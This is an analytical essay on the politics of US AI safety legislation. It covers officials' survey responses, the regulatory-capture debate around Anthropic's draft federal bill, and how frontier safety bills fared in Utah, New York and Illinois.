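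Clayton was the executive director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds. Those companies stood to lose business if courts used risk scores to release more people without bail. He was central to drafting and amending the bill. Legislators therefore heard the case for transparency from an established industry that wanted to restrain a new technology, and Republicans who usually listen to business had a reason to support regulation.

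As in Wiener's move from SB 1047 to SB 53, the word "transparency" was more appealing, but it also accurately described a weaker law.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Changes in opinion are easier to interpret when the question stays the same. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

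| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Republican support for regulation rose by 25 points, even though the researchers described regulation the same way in both surveys. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, but other things happened that year, and the surveys reached different people. Hatz and colleagues also could not establish statistically that Republicans had moved more than Democrats.

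Support for particular policies did not change significantly. Officials may have become keener on regulation in general but not on any specific rule, just as more state legislators favoured regulating now than favoured formal regulation. But each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so the survey could have missed moderate changes. Across both years, 72 per cent supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are "safe, robust, and fair". That phrase covers both catastrophe and discrimination, so the survey can't show which concern officials had in mind.

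Democratic and Republican officials gave similar answers about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more likely to support regulating it. Convincing a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to win their support for a bill if they doubt that government rules are the right response.

Hatz and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they asked a randomly chosen group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 on a five-point scale from negative to positive. Those who read the prompt were 0.12 points more positive (95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Campaigners against extinction risk often appeal to future generations, but this prompt mentioned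 neither a danger nor a bill. The experiment therefore tested whether thinking about the distant future changes officials' view of AI, not whether a warning about extinction would change their votes.

### Briefings on extinction risk

Legislators usually hear about AI from people with a stake in the outcome. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Campaign groups try to reach legislators in other ways, including private briefings.

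ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to act on the risk of extinction from AI, has published an account of its briefings to British parliamentarians on that risk. The account can show that some politicians are willing to discuss extinction, which is useful to know because the subject did so badly in Seismic's test on the public. It is much weaker evidence that the argument changes minds, because ControlAI has an interest in publicising its successes and parliamentarians who agree to a meeting may already be worried about AI. There was also no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard a case for regulating AI companies without any mention of extinction.

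Some groups show legislators what AI can do instead of describing it. According to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, the American nonprofit CivAI has presented its demonstrations to a multistate group of state lawmakers who were studying AI regulation. A demonstration might make a danger more believable, as the attack on Hugging Face did for Engagious's focus groups. But it also gives legislators new evidence, so framing alone would not explain its effect.

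An experiment could measure how a briefing affects legislators' positions, and researchers have tried this on subjects other than AI. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) studied how staff briefings, cues from colleagues and group discussion affect legislators' positions. He said in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he had worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 of its members on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and chose four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who were briefed on a bill with the positions of those who were not.

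A researcher could adapt this method by briefing every legislator on the same AI safety bill, telling half that it guards against catastrophe and half that it sets rules for AI companies. The main difficulty would be the small number of legislators. With 75 legislators divided between the two briefings and opinion fairly evenly split, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 23 points either side of the estimated effect. Even with 129 legislators, the number who answered the survey of state legislators, it would extend about 17 points either way. Legislators who heard different descriptions might also discuss them with each other before the vote. To detect an effect of a few points, like those in some tests on the public, a researcher would have to combine results from many legislatures and record how members voted.

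## When is a safety bill called regulatory capture, and is the charge right?

Legislators often judge an AI bill by who supports it. They may take an AI developer's support as a sign that the rules are workable, or as a sign that the developer expects to profit from them. The second interpretation treats the bill as regulatory capture, which is one version of the industry-regulation frame. The theory of regulatory capture is much older than the debate about AI.

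### How a rule can profit the companies it binds

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation. A licence requirement keeps newcomers out, so the established firms can charge more. One of his examples was American aviation, where the federal regulator had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules tend to have two kinds of supporter. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. With AI safety bills, the Baptists are people who fear an AI-assisted biological attack, and the bootlegger is a developer that expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. A bootlegger's gain does not prove that the rule is bad, since Sunday drinking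 may do harm regardless of who profits from the ban.

To see where the profit comes from, suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year, whatever its size, and developers normally keep 10 per cent of their revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the law | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.4% | 20% |
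| Profit before the law | $50 million | $1 million |
| Profit after the law | $48 million | Loss of $1 million |

The small developer cannot continue like this for long. If two small developers close and the large one picks up all their customers, its revenue rises by $20 million and its profit by $2 million, which covers what the law costs it. Any further closures leave the large developer better off than it was without the law.

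Exempting small companies removes this gain. If the law covers only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, the small developer pays nothing and keeps its customers, while the large one is $2 million poorer. Most of SB 53's duties work roughly this way. Some critics of state regulation accept the principle too. Dean Ball, the sceptic who helped write the September 2024 poll on SB 1047, has drafted a federal statute whose transparency rules apply "only to the largest AI developers".

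A threshold based on computing alone would protect start-ups less. A company with $10 million in revenue that trained a model above 10^26 operations would have to comply, as it already must with SB 53's rule on reporting incidents. But if its training run cost $100 million, the law would add only 2 per cent to that cost, so paying for computing would be a much bigger obstacle than paying for compliance. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would add a revenue test for "frontier developers" as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

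Anthropic (2026) combined the two kinds of test in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of policy proposals. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, if they earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that has nothing to sell yet.

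Thresholds still leave some ways for a law to favour incumbents. Investors back start-ups in the hope that they will grow, so heavy duties that begin at $500 million could lower the value of a company well below that line. Some safety duties also assume that the developer still controls the model, but open-weight developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. In a letter to Governor Newsom in October 2026, Anthropic opposed a requirement for "kill switches" that shut down whole models. According to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it preferred measures such as disabling a single AI agent or cutting off a customer. A company can do both when it runs its models on its own servers, but once it has released a model's weights, it cannot do either to the copies other people are running, whatever its revenue.

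Companies can also gain influence after a law passes, when someone has to decide what counts as an adequate safety test. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help, and the dominant companies often supply it.

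### The charge from the right and from the left

The best-known accusation came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

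Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). In Sacks's account, then, the catastrophic-risk frame is a way to win support for rules that keep start-ups out. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejected the claim, and that the technology investor Reid Hoffman took the company's side.

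Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same charge a year earlier. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the group Freedom with AI, which called the bill a "play for regulatory capture" by big companies with closed models. The Chamber itself argued that the bill favoured the largest companies by putting heavier duties on developers of new foundation models than on those adapting existing ones. That argument is hard to reconcile with the final bill, which covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million to train.

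Critics on the left also accuse AI companies of capture, but they usually mean that the rules are too weak or too narrow. On this view, a company supports a law on bioweapons and rogue models to avoid one on fraud, discrimination or jobs. A 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), is subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*.

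The largest study in this tradition is Birhane, Angius and colleagues' *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). The researchers went through news articles published around major global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can document the methods journalists noticed, but they are weaker evidence of how often those methods changed a law.

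If the right's version of the charge is correct, large developers should welcome strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, whereas if the left's version is correct, they should resist strict rules and support mild ones. A company could partly fit both predictions by supporting a law that requires practices it already follows and its rivals do not.

### Motive, influence and benefit

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as occurring when a policy goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both sides tend to argue about what companies secretly want, but this definition does not include motive. A company that sincerely fears catastrophe could therefore capture a regulator by persuading it to adopt a bad rule, while support for a good law would not be capture even if the company's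 reasons were cynical.

Evidence of influence would show that a company's actions changed a bill's text or the votes on it. Evidence of benefit would show that the company gained relative to what would have happened otherwise, so it depends on the alternative considered. SB 53 costs Anthropic money compared with no law, but saves it money compared with SB 1047, because SB 53 has no compulsory audit or duty of reasonable care. Critics on the right generally compare a bill with no law, and critics on the left compare it with a stronger one, which is partly why one side can call a bill too strict while the other calls it too weak.

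In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies using regulation to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of the experts in those interviews doubted that it was happening. One thought AI developers had no such aim because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The other said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This reason holds up better, because a $2 million compliance cost is 0.2 per cent of a billion-dollar run.

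The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by lobbying and other advocacy in 13. Companies can set the agenda by publishing their own safety policies, which then become the obvious model for a law. SB 53 fits this description because its requirements, according to Anthropic, "would formalize practices" already in use. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such a law because it spares them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Wei and colleagues also noted that companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private.

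The study has limits as a guide to later bills. It recorded the impressions of a small group of experts, recruited partly through personal referrals, before the fight over SB 1047. Most of them did not think that American AI policy had been captured at that point. They also proposed 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even experts who agreed about a company's influence might disagree about whether the result was capture. Wei and colleagues are wary of the accusation itself, noting that companies sometimes make it when it seems to serve their interests, and the same caution applies to a venture capitalist who defends start-ups.

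### What the large developers did

SB 1047 is the best evidence against the right's version of the charge. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, which makes little sense if they expected the bill to protect them from competition. Anthropic gave it measured support, and only after amendments had softened it. Two years later, large developers were still spending against regulation. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a report that Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million.

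AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 is less reassuring to critics on the left. The companies' lobbying may have contributed to the veto and to the milder law that followed. If a stronger law would have served the public better, that influence would meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture. But there is also an innocent explanation, that companies pointed out real flaws and the legislature fixed them, and we can't tell from the public record which is closer to the truth.

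The record in California gives little support to Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills. The state Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously before most of the concessions to industry, and the three organisations that sponsored the bill were not AI developers. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53, but the report by Newsom's own experts also helped. The claim about harm to start-ups is also weak, because companies below the revenue threshold escape most of SB 53's duties. If Anthropic gained an advantage, it was mainly over other large developers with less thorough safety programmes.

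OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In 2024 it argued that risks such as biological weapons were a matter for the federal government, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules. This might be a sincere and consistent view, or it might be a way to replace several state laws with one that OpenAI could more easily influence. Its response to a strong federal law that left stricter state laws in place would be better evidence of its motive.

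The details of such rules matter as much as whether they are mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal blueprint that OpenAI had published in June and found that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on methods that did not yet exist. The companies with the most experience of testing their own models would have a head start in developing those methods.

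Two California bills addressed who should check AI systems. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and its early text gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A company that backs a bill like SB 813 gets a defence it can use in court, while a bill like AB 1405 offers it much less, mainly auditors whom the public may find more credible.

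*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a serious argument for private certifiers. It warns that a central government regulator would attract lobbying from AI companies and from other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities and media companies. It also observes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulations to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. Private certifiers would reduce dependence on one agency, but a certifier that developers choose and pay has its own reason to be lenient.

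### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated the draft AEGIS Act in Congress in September 2026, and Politico published it on 16 October. The draft is the most direct evidence of what an AI company asks for when it writes the law. It requires safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, much as the state laws do. It also requires regular reviews by outside evaluators. The dispute was mostly about what would happen if a model turned out to be dangerous.

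Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal department could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but keep laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

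Anthropic's public proposals before and after the draft make a useful comparison, because critics can then hold the company to its own standard.

| Question | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, September 2026 | Amodei's outline, 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would state safety laws survive? | Congress should displace them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Not on disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Yes, states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum |
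| Who could stop a dangerous model? | Several options, from direct orders by an agency to lawsuits | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Government could block training or use if capabilities outran safeguards |
| Who would evaluate models? | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed and randomly assigned | Evaluators registered with Commerce, whom developers could pay | Government agencies or licensed third parties for mandatory tests |

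The draft's position on preemption is hard to reconcile with the June framework. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any government standard to meet. The framework had warned about "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

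Hashim also argues that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The judge would have to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill had made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

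Mother Jones criticised the list of risks for leaving out harms such as AI-powered fraud, and argued that the draft would concentrate power in one agency under a friendly administration. But the administration had not always been friendly to Anthropic. The Pentagon banned the company in February, and in June the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces at length. Cimino said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that the damage threshold came directly from California law. He compared the court procedure to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and argued that the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He also said that the draft preserved companies'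 liability under state common law and would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. He conceded that the wording on preemption was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, agreed that the power over internal use was a big improvement but did not accept the comparison with workplace hazards, because an AI catastrophe might be irreversible. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also objected that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have met the damage threshold. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But Cimino had already pointed out that the draft would require a report when a model broke containment and gained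 access to outside systems.

Independent commentators were less hostile than the backlash suggested. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had gone. He and Hashim both considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim thought it had better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

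The evidence suggests a self-interested motive. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had just seen the government take its best products off the market, so a slow procedure overseen by a judge would suit it. Mowshowitz concluded that the company was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. But people with no stake in the company also disliked how the government acted in June. The Institute for Law & AI called it a "de facto licensing regime" and said federal legislation was urgently needed. The draft might not even have prevented the June suspension, which relied on export controls, since Cimino said it left those powers in place.

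The evidence of influence is weaker. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but its draft has not become law. The clearest example of influence so far is that critics got Anthropic to promise changes within days.

Whether there is evidence that the companies would benefit again depends on the comparison. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft would make it harder for the government to stop any large developer's model. It would also replace several sets of state reporting rules with one, though it would add compulsory outside evaluation, which California and New York lack. Little of this would hurt start-ups, which the framework's thresholds exempt. The draft therefore fits Sacks's charge much less well than the left's, which is that companies seek a weaker law than the public might otherwise get.

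Amodei's November outline complicates that judgement. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it asks for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, and would keep companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Those terms would be a substantial burden on Anthropic. But the company itself plans to try only a 14-day wait, and an outline commits it to much less than a law would. It also has a commercial reason to want a compulsory delay, since a developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the same company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Some critics thought the outline too weak, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans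 to control.

### Does a company's endorsement help a bill?

A company's endorsement may help a bill by reassuring legislators who worry that the rules will drive its industry away. The effect might be strongest among Republicans, who gave more weight to private companies' views than Democrats did in the survey by Jacobson and colleagues.

An endorsement also gives opponents an argument. Sacks could present state safety laws as one company's business strategy because Anthropic had publicly supported them. Warnings about catastrophe may likewise be less persuasive when they come from people who sell AI. Engagious found that AI executives' warnings did not move conservatives in its focus groups. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the leak of the draft bill put Anthropic on the defensive among safety advocates. But those advocates mostly objected to the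 bill's contents, so their reaction is poor evidence of how Anthropic's name affects a bill's reception.

The legislative record cannot show whether company endorsements affect legislators' support for a bill, because companies often negotiate changes before they endorse it, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. A legislator who became more favourable then could have been responding to the changes or to the endorsement. The experiments on AI policy by Schiff and Schiff, Toscano and Stone, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary company endorsement.

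An experiment that did so would also need to vary what people knew about the endorser. Some participants would read that a large AI developer supported the bill, some that it opposed the bill, and some nothing about its position. Half of each of the first two groups would also learn whether the bill applied to that developer and exempted start-ups. If hearing of the endorsement lowered support for the bill, but learning who would have to comply restored it, then much of the capture charge's persuasiveness would come from people guessing wrongly about what the bill says.

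## Did similar bills fare differently in Utah, New York and Illinois?

Utah, New York and Illinois all took up frontier safety bills in 2025 or 2026. Utah's Republican legislature let its bill die after the White House objected. New York enacted a law, and an industry-funded group then spent millions to keep the law's author out of Congress. Illinois passed a bill with compulsory audits almost unanimously. All three bills took much of their text from the same template, so comparing them can show something about how descriptions and political signals affect a bill's reception, although the sponsors, parties and dates also differed.

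### Utah led with children

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The substitute version, in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), has two sets of duties. The first closely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing, revenue and harm. The second, which has no counterpart in SB 53, would require a large developer to publish a child protection plan if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to use it. The plan would cover the risk of the chatbot treating a minor in a way that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a human did it. Breaking either set of duties would carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

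Fiefia could truthfully have presented this bill as protection against catastrophe or as protection for children. His launch statement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, mentioned both children and "the most severe risks" from advanced AI. At the committee hearing on 27 January, he began with the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide and whose parents are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes him blaming a decision that put "speed and market pressure ahead of safety". His argument combined child safety with the accountability version of the industry-regulation frame. Raine's case illustrated only the child-protection half of the bill, because a single death is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

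The polling had the same gap. Fiefia's announcement claimed that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported the bill. According to TechBuzz News (2026), however, the 90 per cent supported making AI developers adopt safety protocols "to protect children", so the figure doesn't measure support for the rest of the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that Encode, an advocacy group that backed HB 286, paid for polling on the bill.

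The emphasis on children shaped who came to the hearing. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven members of the public who spoke for the bill, at least five of them from groups concerned with children or parents. Two people spoke against it. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had also sponsored SB 53, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt helped Fiefia present the bill. The committee approved it 8–0, with two members absent. KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies* reports that legislators left other meetings to have their picture taken with him, which makes the vote harder to interpret.

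The child-safety provisions also attracted most of the specific criticism. May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, a Utah nonprofit that promotes technology, said the bill left companies to work out what "severe emotional distress" in a child meant. Andrew Wood of the trade group TechNet objected to combining child safety with "highly technical frontier model safety requirements". He also used the burden frame, calling the bill overly prescriptive and warning that it would make Utah an outlier. Two Republicans on the committee voted yes but had doubts. Paul Cutler wanted clearer definitions, and Leah Hansen said families were also responsible for children's safety. Neither news report quotes anyone at the hearing who dismissed the risk of catastrophe.

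Fiefia had tried to answer the objection that the bill was burdensome in advance. He told the committee that it contained no content mandates, did not require government approval of models, and no longer included a compulsory outside audit, which he had already removed. He acknowledged that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part.

### The letter from the White House

The full House took up HB 286 on 5 February. Fiefia told Adam Raine's story again, and the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's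 AI Agenda", and gave no reasons.

Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before the House set the bill aside. The bill history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set the bill aside first, so the memo cannot have caused the initial delay, but private pressure might have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to proceed, and that one had told him no change would satisfy the administration. The bill died in the House without a floor vote when the session ended on 6 March, although some later reports say it died in the Senate.

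Two Utah legislators supplied reasons that the memo lacked. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security, but did not explain how. The Speaker of the House, Mike Schultz, objected to states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", as Cabrera (2026) reported in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*. The bill's text gives little support to this objection about state authority. Its safety duties applied to developers, its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity, and companies could redact their published plans to protect national security.

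The administration's wider policy is a better guide to what "AI Agenda" meant. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that excessive state regulation prevented this. He objected both to the burden on industry and to states' authority to impose it. But the order exempted child safety from the federal preemption it called for, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). The administration therefore had less reason to oppose the child-safety half of HB 286, which Fiefia talked about most.

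Even Governor Spencer Cox, who defended Utah's right to regulate, gave reasons that supported only the bill's child protections. He said it was "one thing" for a company to develop a model in competition with China, but he would get involved when companies sold "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". A state could regulate chatbots on those grounds and still leave the models themselves to Washington. Fiefia's emphasis on children may therefore have won sympathy for the bill without giving Republicans a reason to defend its frontier safety plans.

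State senator Daniel McCay made the clearest attack on the catastrophic-risk frame after the bill had died. McCay, a Republican whose seat Fiefia was seeking, told AP he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations" (*Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, 2026). He pointed out that the bill went beyond child safety, and said it would have driven Utah out of the AI business.

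On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking for less federal pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They called state action on AI "fully consistent with conservative principles", but their letter came too late to help HB 286, which had three days left.

Fiefia beat McCay in the Republican primary on 23 June by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He had made AI regulation central to his campaign and openly disagreed with Trump about it. Republican voters in his district evidently did not consider that disqualifying. The margin can't show how many of them supported him because of it, since the candidates also differed in other ways, and one activist at a Fiefia event told AP he wasn't sure whether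 AI was something to be scared of.

### New York's law and the campaign against its author

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former data scientist at the software company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act. The legislature first passed a version that was tougher than SB 53. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, that version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments lowered the penalties and narrowed the coverage, as described earlier, and brought the law much closer to California's disclosure model.

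Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan and cited the act as evidence of how he would handle AI if elected. His campaign relied on the accountability frame. He told AP that technology companies were making an example of him, and that if he lost, their "intimidation" of Congress would have succeeded. News reports of the act emphasized catastrophe more. Newsday, for example, explained the act with a scenario in which AI melts down nuclear power plants.

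Bores meant Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates). Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*.

The Verge (2026) reported that, from December, voters received mailers and advertisements that called Bores anti-AI and pro-regulation and highlighted his authorship of the RAISE Act. These named a safety law but presented it as industry regulation. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, is therefore only partly right to claim that the group's attack advertisements did not mention his support for AI safety because the group's own position was so unpopular.

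The group's next advertisement accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by "building and selling the tech for ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores has said he left the company over its immigration enforcement work, and his campaign called the advertisement false and defamatory, according to a City & State article reposted on Longterm Wiki. The switch to immigration suggests that the group expected Democratic voters in Manhattan to care more about deportations than about the burden on AI companies. The group may also have learned that its first message was not working, but nobody has published its research.

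Leading the Future also turned the capture accusation against Bores personally. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send him to Congress. Political committees with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting Bores, compared with Leading the Future's $8.15 million, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

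Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, with 35.0 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 per cent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios noted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so voters did not reject AI safety legislation by choosing him. Another candidate, Jack Schlossberg, had called the act "watered down". Leading the Future did not endorse any of Bores's rivals, possibly because the main ones did not share its views on regulation either.

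The attacks may even have helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. One of his allies told The Verge that the group had made AI regulation "top of mind" for voters. His allies had an obvious reason to say so, and his support might have grown anyway as people learned who the candidates were. More than twice as much money was spent for him as against him, so the result is poor evidence of what either side's message did. The race was also unusual. By late June, the AI industry's political committees had taken part in 35 elections, and Fortune (2026) reported that this was the only one in which the two sides had opposed each other.

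### Illinois kept its audits and its Republicans

Illinois's SB 315 required audits, yet it met far less resistance than Utah's milder HB 286. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52–5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110–0 on 27 May. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for it.

Supporters described the Illinois bill in different ways, and a Republican could vote for it on any of these grounds. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Democratic sponsor, spoke of preventing catastrophe, but in the same statement also called the law bipartisan and talked about transparency and accountability. Governor JB Pritzker, also a Democrat, said it made Illinois a national leader in "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST.

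The reported arguments against SB 315 were narrower than those against SB 1047. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that no credible market of independent AI auditors existed yet and that even 18 months was a short time to create one (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). With this argument, the association accepted that a law might come and disputed whether companies could comply with one part of it. Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat who worked on the bill, replied that legislators had looked into this and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the audits.

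The legislature kept the audits but amended the bill to specify who could be an auditor and what an audit should include. The amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes these negotiations. Some Republicans may therefore have voted for SB 315 because they had helped to fix it, whatever they thought of its framing.

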